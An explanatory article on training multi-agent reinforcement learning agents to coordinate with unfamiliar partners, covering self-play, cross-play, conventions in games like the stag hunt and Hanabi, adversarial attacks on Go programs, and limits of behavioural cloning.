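# Training agents to generalise to unseen other agents: self-play, imitation and equilibrium assumptions

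## What does it mean to play well with an unfamiliar agent?

A program that learns to drive in a simulator among copies of itself may settle on keeping left and avoid collisions throughout its training. In a town where everyone keeps right, it steers into oncoming traffic, and its training scores will have given its designers no warning. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) use this example in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* to introduce a general problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The problem is how to train an agent that does well among agents that took no part in its training. These other agents are called its partners here, whether they are people or programs, teammates or rivals.

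Designers can seldom train an agent in the real town, because deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, needs orders of magnitude more experience than a person does. Instead, they train the agent in simulation and release it afterwards. A simulator can reproduce the road and the cars, but the designer still has to decide how the other drivers behave. Sometimes the designer also has a few records of what the real drivers did in particular situations, but usually too few to copy their whole way of driving.

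Language models can fail in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment that gave two GPT-3.5 models extra training on traffic rules. One model learned the US practice of yielding to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian practice of yielding to the left. Each rule was sound on its own, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Both models had learned from written examples, so this kind of failure can also occur when agents have not taught themselves habits in simulation.

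### Games, policies and best responses

The formal setting is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step, every player $i$ receives a full or partial observation of the game's state $s$ and chooses an action. The state and the actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$'s action, or probabilities over actions, for each observation or history of observations. The symbol $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for player $i$'s expected total reward, usually with later rewards counted for less.

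A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that makes $V_i$ as large as possible while the others' policies stay fixed. This gives "playing well" an exact meaning. An agent plays well with certain partners to the extent that the shortfall

$$\max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

is small. The measure depends on who the partners are, and a policy with no shortfall among one group can have a large one among another.

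A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. John Nash defined it in 1950 and showed that it always exists. For Markov games, Shapley proved existence with two players of opposed interests, and Fink extended the result to many players with mixed interests, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. Players may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment process meeting a short list of natural conditions is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

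Many games have several equilibria, and a convention is the one a group has settled on. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if a player who follows one while their partners follow the other is no longer part of an equilibrium.

### The driving game and the stag hunt

In the smallest game with incompatible conventions, two drivers each pick a side of the road. Each earns 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise.

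| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria. Both drivers can keep left, both can keep right, or each can toss a fair coin to choose a side. If the partner keeps left with probability $q$, keeping left earns $q$ on average and keeping right earns $1-q$. These are equal only at $q = 1/2$, so when both drivers toss a fair coin, each earns 1/2 on average and neither can gain by changing strategy. This mixed equilibrium is fragile, because any bias in the partner's coin makes one side strictly better. Drivers hardly ever randomise, but the textbook version of the game in LibreTexts' *Examples* describes two pedestrians in a hallway who do, both stepping to one side and then both to the other.

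The payoffs in the driving game don't favour left over right. A driver who has mastered one convention earns 0 with a partner who follows the other, although both want the same thing. In two-player chess, Go and poker, by contrast, one side's gain is the other's loss, and an equilibrium policy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, though knowing the opponent's habits may let a player win more.

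In the stag hunt, one convention is also better than the other. Two players each choose to hunt a stag or to forage. Catching the stag takes both players, so each gets 5 if both hunt, and a lone hunter gets 0. A forager gets 1 whatever the other player does.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting earns $5p$ on average and foraging earns 1, so hunting is better only when $p > 1/5$. The game has two pure equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both forage. It also has a mixed equilibrium, where each player hunts with probability $1/5$ and earns 1 on average, the same as by foraging.

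The threshold also affects which equilibrium players reach through learning. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) considers players who hold a belief about $p$, choose the best response to it, and revise it after seeing what their partner did. Two players who both start above 1/5 will hunt, see each other hunt, and keep hunting, while two who both start below it will forage and keep foraging. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium. If each starting belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, both players start above the threshold 64% of the time and both start below it 4% of the time. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

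With payoffs of 5, 0 and 1, a player who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt or forage should hunt, so hunting looks easy to learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer call joint foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, the one that a player in complete doubt would choose, but that holds only when the threshold exceeds one half. Hunting is harder to learn when it takes skill. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version on an 8-by-8 grid, the two agents must step on the stag at the same moment, which a beginner who wanders about rarely manages. The effective $p$ is therefore low early in training, whatever the partner may be trying to do.

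### Self-play, cloning and cross-play

In self-play, the other agents in the simulator are copies or past versions of the learning agent. If training converges, it reaches an equilibrium, but the designer does not choose which one. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents together in a grid-world traffic game and repeated the training 20 times, some groups ended up keeping to the left and others to the right.

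Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, starts from the records. Given a set $D$ of pairs $(s, a)$, each a situation and the action that someone took in it, it looks for the policy that makes those actions most probable, that is, the one that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

No reward appears in this formula. Cloning never asks whether an action was any good, while self-play never consults what real partners do.

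Testing every agent on its eventual partners would be expensive, and researchers commonly substitute cross-play: they train the same method several times from different random seeds and pair agents from separate runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the definitions for two-player games in which the players share one reward. Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the expected reward when $\pi^1$ takes the first seat and $\pi^2$ the second. The self-play score of a run is $J$ for its own pair. The cross-play score of runs $A$ and $B$ is

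$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left( J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2) \right),$$

and the scores for a method are averages over all its runs and all pairs of different runs. In the driving game, if half the runs settle on each side, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score about 1/2. Real gaps can be far wider. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured one in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see one another's cards but not their own. A leading self-play method of the time scored 23.97 with its training partners and 2.52 across runs.

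Agents with a low cross-play score are unlikely to coordinate well with people, since they coordinate poorly even with agents from other runs of their own training code. A high score is much weaker evidence that they will coordinate well. Suppose that every run in the stag hunt ends in foraging. Self-play and cross-play scores are then both 1, so the gap is zero, but the agent still forgoes 4 points each time it meets a hunter. In Hanabi, a high cross-play score similarly failed to carry over to play with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with a self-play agent that scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents differing only in their seed. With the club members, it averaged 9.15. The players were not experts, which accounts for some of the drop, but the same people averaged 15.75 with a bot trained by another method.

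Agents tested in cross-play may resemble each other more than independently built agents would when they come from a single codebase. Wolski and colleagues tested this for one training method by varying the details of its implementation. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 with each other, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. This suggests that programming details made little difference for that method in the one game tested, but it doesn't show how such agents would perform with partners that learned in an entirely different way.

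### What the agent may know about its partners

An agent that knows nothing about its partners has only the rules of the game to go on. In the driving game it can toss a fair coin, which secures an average of 1/2 against any partner. In the stag hunt it can forage and secure 1. To do better, it has to guess how its partner thinks. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers, where two strangers earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9, two careful strangers should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without having talked. This reasoning works only if the partner reasons the same way. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an independently trained partner at first meeting. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) formalises the agents' ignorance of each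 other by assuming that designers train them separately, with no shared names for the actions and no agreed way to break ties.

An agent can use a few observations of its partner to estimate what the partner does in the situations they cover. If a partner has hunted on three days out of ten, the best guess for $p$ is 0.3, hunting earns 1.5 on average, and the agent should hunt. With enough records, the agent could predict its partners accurately. Hu and colleagues point out that it would then only have to learn a best response to its predictions, which is an ordinary single-agent task. But in all but very small games, most situations never appear in a small set of records. For example, a record of a driver keeping left on one street fits both a driver who keeps left everywhere and one who keeps left only on that street.

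An agent can assume that its unfamiliar partners already play some equilibrium. This assumption alone doesn't identify which one, since the partners might all keep to the left of the road, all keep to the right, or toss coins. A few observations can settle the question. Seeing a partner keep left once rules out the convention of keeping right, and seeing it five times in a row makes coin tossing an unlikely explanation, because coin tossing would produce that run with probability 1/32. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the general method, which is to find the equilibrium that makes the recorded actions most probable. Enumerating equilibria is impractical in large games, so they use observationally augmented self-play as a practical substitute.

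The assumption of equilibrium play can also mislead an agent, as in the stag hunt. Suppose a partner hunts one day in ten, and the agent's single record comes from that day. An agent that assumes equilibrium play and ignores the mixed equilibrium concludes that the partner is a hunter. It hunts too and earns an average of 0.5 a day, half of what it would have earned by foraging. If the partner instead hunts three days in ten and the single record shows it foraging, the same agent forages and earns 1 a day, when hunting would have earned an average of 1.5. Neither partner is playing an equilibrium strategy, and in both cases counting how often the partner hunted over enough days would have led the agent to the better choice.

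### New partners bring new states

Machine learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike anything seen in training. For an agent that interacts with other agents, this can mean that the situation is new, as when a driver first encounters snow, or that the partner is new.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied partners and environments separately. In their task, two agents earn a reward by reaching the same one of two goals and staying there. Ordinary self-play agents failed when the goals moved to new positions. Self-play agents trained on many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both changed at once, they earned about half as much as agents trained on varied positions and varied partners. But Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work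 in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which training in many kitchens was enough to improve self-play agents' cooperation with people they had never met.

One reason for the overlap is that partners help determine which states arise. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the distribution of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in a game, depends on every player's policy. Replacing one player therefore shifts the whole distribution, and the agent has to act in states where it has little or no practice, even though the rules and surroundings have not changed.

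In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a giver that learned alongside it. In two training runs, the robot completed 95% and 90% of handovers with its own giver, but 31% with scripted givers it had never encountered. When the researchers changed only the original giver's starting time, delaying it by one second, success fell to 6% in one run and 34% in the other. In the first run, the robot normally met the parcel 9 cm from the offer point with an open hand. With the delayed giver, it met the parcel 30 cm away with its fingers already 42% closed, and the share of attempts that produced a stable grasp fell from 99% to 13%. Pairing each robot with the giver from the other run (cross-play) would have revealed little of this. The robots still succeeded 96% and 80% of the time, because both givers had learned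 to start immediately.

When Khoshnazar and colleagues continued the training with random delays in the giver's start, success with the scripted strangers rose to about 80%, against 35% and 41% for robots given the same amount of extra training without delays. Such variety helps when strangers' behaviour leads the agent into states it has not practised in. The driving game has only one state, and every driver has practised in it. A driver who keeps left and meets one who keeps right does not know which side the other will take, and cannot learn this from more practice on the road.

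## Why does self-play alone fail with unfamiliar partners?

Self-play trains an agent without real partners, which does no harm in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-handed poker, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A theorem from 1928 explains why an agent trained only against itself can face any opponent in these games, but one step of the argument fails in almost all other games.

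### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

Write $V(x, y)$ for the first player's expected reward when the first player uses policy $x$ and the second uses policy $y$. The second player then receives $-V(x, y)$. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem,

$$\max_x \min_y V(x,y) = \min_y \max_x V(x,y).$$

The left side is the most the first player can secure against an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest reward the second player can hold the first player to when the first player always replies perfectly. Both sides equal the value of the game. Schmid (2021) shows in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that the policies that secure this value are exactly the Nash equilibrium policies. An agent that plays an equilibrium policy therefore earns at least the value against any opponent, and it does not lose on average if it plays both seats equally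 often.

It doesn't matter if separate training runs reach different equilibria. Suppose one run ends with the pair $(a, b)$ and another with $(c, d)$. Then

$$V(a,b) \le V(a,d) \le V(c,d) \le V(c,b) \le V(a,b).$$

The first and third inequalities hold because the second player minimises $V$, and $b$ and $d$ are its best responses to $a$ and $c$. The other two hold because $c$ and $a$ are the first player's best responses to $d$ and $b$. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four values are equal. Neither player can therefore gain by deviating from $(a, d)$, a pair that never trained together. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

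A policy with this guarantee may still not be a best response to its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy picks each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every round.

Self-play has produced very strong players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game. Two players expand across a grid, see only the cells near their own, and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only its current self, with no human games and a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. *Mastering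 the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that learned an approximate equilibrium by self-play and reached the level of human experts in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Straka and colleagues report that Sokota and colleagues have since reached superhuman play in Stratego with a single self-play learner.

### Where the argument breaks

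In the driving game, both players receive $V$. If $b$ is a best response to $a$, then $V(a,b)$ is now at least as large as $V(a,d)$, so the first inequality in the chain reverses, and so does the third. The four values no longer have to be equal. If one run keeps left and the other keeps right, the values are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

The argument can fail with more than two players, even when all rewards still sum to zero. Schmid points out that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who has no moves and whose reward is the negative of the other two players' total. For example, if an insurer pays each driver 1 whenever they pass each other safely, the game is zero-sum with three players, but drivers from different towns still crash.

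If a game has $m$ incompatible conventions and each run is equally likely to settle on any of them, two separate runs agree with probability $1/m$. For example, suppose a speaker has to tell a listener which of 3 things it has seen by sending one of 20 symbols. A working code gives each thing its own symbol, so there are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ equally good codes, and two runs find the same one with probability 1/6,840.

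Partial overlap between codes doesn't help. The speaker's symbol has the same meaning in the listener's code with probability 1/20. With probability 17/20 it isn't in the listener's code at all, and the listener can only guess, with one chance in three of being right. The total chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{17}{20} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3},$$

so the listener would do just as well by ignoring the message.

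Training runs reach conventions with large basins of attraction more often, whether or not their rewards are high. If the forager's reward in the stag hunt rises from 1 to 4, hunting together still earns more, at 5, but hunting is the better choice only when the partner hunts with probability above 4/5. Both players then start above this threshold 4% of the time and below it 64% of the time, the reverse of the earlier odds. Most pairs will learn to forage, but a village that agreed long ago to hunt will keep hunting.

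Let $p_k$ be the probability that a run ends in convention $k$. Two runs agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, but a run agrees with partners who all follow convention $h$ only with probability $p_h$. If 95% of runs reach one convention and people follow the only other one, the runs agree with each other 90.5% of the time and with people 5% of the time. Cross-play would look excellent. If matching pays $g$ and mismatching pays $l$, the average loss from meeting these people instead of a copy is

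$$(1 - p_h)(g - l).$$

### Hanabi and the effect of randomness in training

Hu and colleagues found a wide gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi, but its size depends heavily on the strength of the entropy bonus, a training incentive to spread probability over several actions instead of committing to one. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained Hanabi agents with this bonus, using a coefficient $\alpha$ to set its strength. They used independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each player treats the others as part of its surroundings. After training, they removed the leftover randomness by making each agent take its most probable action.

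| Players | Self-play, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Cross-play, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Self-play, higher $\alpha$ | Cross-play, higher $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. With the small bonus, self-play scores show no sign of a problem, but cross-play scores between agents from different runs fall sharply as the number of players increases. Simple counting may explain part of this drop. If each player comes from a different run, and each run settles on one of $m$ equally likely conventions, all $n$ players share a convention with probability $1/m^{\,n-1}$.

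A small game shows why the larger entropy bonus helps. Two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Ordinary self-play settles on the first or second action, so agents from separate runs average 0 when paired, although the third action would have earned 1 with any partner. With a partner who picks at random, the first action earns an average of $(2 - 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ and the third earns 1. A strong entropy bonus keeps the training partner random enough for the agent to learn to prefer the third action.

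Forkel and colleagues prove more generally that, in any fully cooperative game with finitely many states and actions, there is a finite $\alpha$ above which learning ends at the same policy from every starting point. That policy treats two options alike whenever the rules give no basis for distinguishing them. The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action after every history, and that the learner follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version also covered the noisy, finite steps of real training, but that part of the proof contained a mistake, and they now state the claim as a conjecture. If the bonus also rewards the agent for steering toward situations where it can be random later, strengthening it can make the policies from different runs differ more.

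Too much entropy can also keep agents from learning a good strategy, as a second toy game shows. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can send Bob one of two free signals, give up 3 points to show him the animal, or end the game for 1 point. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he makes a mistake. A private code earns 10 in self-play and −10 with a partner who learned the opposite code, while showing the animal earns 7 with anyone. With enough entropy, the agents learned to show it. When the penalty for showing was raised from 3 to 8, showing was still the best option with a stranger, earning 2 points. But Alice's training partner now acted too randomly for showing to be worthwhile, so she took the 1 point instead. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at values of $\alpha$ so high that the agents could no longer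 learn to play effectively.

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, trains directly for the same even-handedness, but it needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance. The Hanabi scores in the table also all come from pairing agents trained with the same method, so they don't measure how well an agent would play with a club player, whose habits can't be predicted from the symmetries of the rules.

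### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy has two-player and many-player versions with nearly the same rules, so the two settings can be compared. In the full game, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Players give their orders simultaneously and usually need temporary allies to advance. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk. An order to support an ally's attack works only if it exactly matches the attack the ally orders, so players who expect different moves from each other waste their turns.

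Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA for this game without human data. On each turn, DORA generates candidate moves for every player, approximates a Nash equilibrium of the one-turn game restricted to those moves, and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. It then trains its estimate of the position's value to match the equilibrium's value. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of this procedure converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but no such proof exists for seven players.

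In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 87% of the available score, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the influence of chance. In the seven-player tests, one agent played against six copies of another, and would score about 14.3% if the two were equally strong. One DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a strong earlier agent built on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

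DORA and SearchBot each did badly as the outsider among copies of the other, which is what one would expect if they follow different conventions. If DORA were simply a weak player, SearchBot should have done well against it. Two DORA runs with different random seeds did nearly as badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% as outsiders. General skill can partly make up for mismatched conventions. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older and much weaker agent built on human games, although SearchBot scored 49.4% against them.

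Another agent in the study gives some support to the idea that the starting policy determines where self-play ends. It started from networks trained on human games, learned by a similar procedure, and scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. The starting point was not the only difference, because the researchers also kept the human-trained network that proposed its candidate moves fixed throughout, which must have kept it close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play from scratch *may* be insufficient for superhuman seven-player Diplomacy. That caution seems right, since the evidence comes from two seeds and the seven-player opponents were all programs.

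### How superhuman Go programs lose

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee holds only for policies that have reached equilibrium, and an agent can beat strong people without having reached it. Bakhtin and colleagues froze the two-player version of DORA and trained a new agent solely to beat it, and the new agent won 90.5% of games.

The standard measure is exploitability, the amount by which an agent's worst-case result falls below the value of the game. An excellent player can be highly exploitable. In Schmid's example, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as bad by this measure as a program that always resigns.

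Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. They trained adversaries on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let them query its network to predict its replies. One adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and fail to protect it from capture. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move, where visits measure the amount of search.

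Both adversaries lose to amateurs, so they did not beat KataGo by being better at Go. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs that lose to the ring attack, and human experts have learned to carry it out unaided. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ positions, and two copies of KataGo presumably seldom steer each other into the ones where the attack works, while an opponent with different aims heads straight for them.

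Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the ring attack, and the program learned to handle the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the repaired versions. A modified ring attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, although *Beyond the Board* gives its win rate at 65,536 visits as only 27%. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, but a further ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

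Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. With enough search, the final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier adversaries it had trained to resist. But it lost 81% of its games at 512 visits against a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. They also replaced the convolutional network that these Go programs shared with a transformer, and the ring attack still worked. They therefore see self-play training as a likely cause, since an opponent identical to the agent in strength and reasoning gives it little reason to explore.

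Unlike most unfamiliar opponents, these adversaries trained against a fixed target that they could query freely. The players on the Generals.io ladder were more typical, and self-play was enough to win 82.5% of 1,147 rated games against them.

### When self-play should be enough

Agents trained by plain self-play sometimes cope with new teammates as well as with new rivals. LeRoy and Kolb (2025) tested this in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, using a simulated task in which two drones chase moving targets with help from two observers. Each agent learned its own policy by independent PPO. In each test episode, a newcomer trained by a different algorithm replaced one agent. The average reward was 129 with the newcomer and 125 without. Agents trained with a rotation of different kinds of teammates averaged 175 with the newcomer, but the difference was not statistically significant because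 rewards varied so much between episodes (standard deviations of 154 and 180).

This evidence is thin because it comes from one task and one kind of newcomer, and three of the four agents in each test were still familiar. The task is a more likely explanation for the result than the training, because nearby drones automatically see any target an observer spots, so the team has no code to agree on. LeRoy and Kolb instead suggest that teammates who keep changing during training stop an agent from settling into arbitrary habits. But the low-entropy Hanabi agents also had partners who changed throughout training, and they still developed habits that strangers could not follow.

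A mismatch between an observer and a drone probably does little harm, so $g - l$ is small in the loss $(1 - p_h)(g - l)$. In a two-player zero-sum game at equilibrium, $g - l$ is exactly zero. Self-play should also be enough when the game leads every learner to the same convention and the partners have found it too, because $p_h$ is then close to 1. In the ten-lever game, if one lever gives a reward of 2 and the other nine give 1, a competent learner and a sensible partner will both usually find the better lever. If the odd lever gives 0.9 instead, self-play runs scatter over the nine that give 1, and two runs agree only one time in nine.

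## Why does imitation alone fail?

A driver can learn which side of the road a town uses by watching its traffic for an hour, but not through any amount of self-play. Behavioural cloning trains a policy directly on records of that traffic, so a cloned driver starts out on the town's side of the road. It does badly in situations that the records don't contain, which it can reach through its own mistakes or because of what other drivers do.

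### How small errors compound

Suppose an expert driver never leaves the road, and a clone trained on the expert's trips makes a wrong move in one road situation out of a hundred. Each wrong move puts the clone on the verge. The expert never drove there, so the clone has no example of how to get back, and it stays on the verge at a cost of 1 per step. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the clone has left the road by step $t$ with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Its expected cost over a trip of $T$ steps is

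$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right),$$

which comes to about 37 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. An error rate of 1% therefore keeps the clone off the road for 37% of the trip. As long as $\varepsilon T$ is small, the sum is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so a trip twice as long costs four times as much. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, for instance, the cost rises from 0.5 over 100 steps to 2 over 200.

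Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total over $T$ steps. If the clone $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations that the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra term is 100, which is already the maximum possible over 100 steps, so the bound is uninformative here. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a task where errors do grow quadratically. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before, receiving the correct previous item in training but its own last prediction in use. By the paper's formula, an error rate of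 1% in training leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. The mismatch between the expert's states, on which the clone trains, and the states the clone reaches itself is usually called covariate shift, a term *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also uses.

To fix this, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation), which needs an expert who can answer questions. It trains a clone on the expert's records, lets the clone act, and asks the expert what to do in each situation the clone reached. It adds the answers to the records, trains a new clone on all of them, and repeats. If the final clone has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it visits itself, its extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong move can add to the total when the expert takes over straight afterwards. From the verge, the expert would steer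 back at once, so $u = 1$ and the extra cost is at most $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. If a wrong move sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $\varepsilon T^2$ again.

Enough records can also solve the problem when there is only one agent, because they reduce $\varepsilon$, but a clone that interacts with other players can fail even when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

### Stay and Deviate

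In a two-player game, a mover chooses either Stay, which ends the game with 0 for both players, or Deviate. After Deviate, a responder chooses one of four replies. One reply gives both players 0, and each of the other three gives the responder −1 and the mover 1.

In the equilibrium that produced the records, the mover always chooses Stay, and the responder knows the correct reply but never has to use it. A clone of this responder matches the records perfectly, however many there are. But it has no example of a reply and no information about rewards, so it can only guess when a mover deviates. If it then picks each of the four replies with probability 1/4, it loses 0.75 on average. No other way of guessing has a better worst case, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so at least one reply, possibly the correct one, has a probability of 1/4 or less.

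DAgger would not help if it gathered its extra data from games between clones, because the cloned mover always chooses Stay and the other player never has to reply. The data would include replies only if someone deviated. An opponent who trains against the clone will deviate every time, much as KataGo's adversaries headed for positions it handled badly. Even a stranger who deviates only out of habit, in one game out of ten, lowers the clone's payoff by 0.075 per game on average.

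### The Nash gap

To measure this weakness, researchers use the Nash gap. In a two-player zero-sum game where $\mu$ is the policy of the player who maximises $V$ and $\nu$ the policy of the player who minimises it,

$$\text{NashGap}(\mu,\nu) = \max_{\mu'} V(\mu',\nu) - \min_{\nu'} V(\mu,\nu').$$

This is the sum of the two players' shortfalls against each other, so it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. For games with any number of players, *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) instead uses the largest shortfall of any one player. The paper contrasts this with the value gap, which is the most that any player loses when clones replace the whole group of experts. In Stay and Deviate, the cloned pair has a value gap of 0 and a Nash gap of 0.75.

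In a zero-sum game, an opponent can push an agent's result below the value of the game by at most the Nash gap. This guarantee fails in the driving game, where two drivers who keep left have a Nash gap of zero but no protection against a driver who keeps right. A small Nash gap is the main goal in the theory of multi-agent imitation, so the theory covers partners who depart from the recorded convention for their own gain, but not partners who learned another convention.

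### What the records must cover

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many records cloning needs in a zero-sum game when the recorded players follow a Nash equilibrium $(\mu^E, \nu^E)$. Let $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the share of time that the pair $(\mu, \nu)$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. Take a clone $\hat\nu$ of the minimising player and an exploiter $\mu$ that plays a best response to it. The important quantity is

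$$\max_s \frac{d^{\mu,\nu^E}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)},$$

which compares how often the exploiter would bring the expert into a state with how often the two experts get there by themselves. If the exploiter spends a tenth of its time in a state that makes up a thousandth of the records, the ratio is 100. The concentrability coefficient $C$ takes this ratio for the worst exploiter of each player and adds the two.

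The ratio enters the proof because the clone's extra loss to the exploiter depends on where it disagrees with the expert, in the states to which the exploiter would take the expert. The records only measure disagreement in the states that the experts visited. To convert one into the other, the proof multiplies by the largest ratio. With $N$ recorded games, $|S|$ states, at most $|A|$ actions per player and a discount factor $\gamma$, the result is that

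$$\text{NashGap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu) \le C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the bound takes four times as many records, and a coefficient ten times as large takes a hundred times as many. In Stay and Deviate, the exploiter goes to a state that never appears in the records. The ratio then has a zero in the denominator, $C$ is infinite, and the bound is empty.

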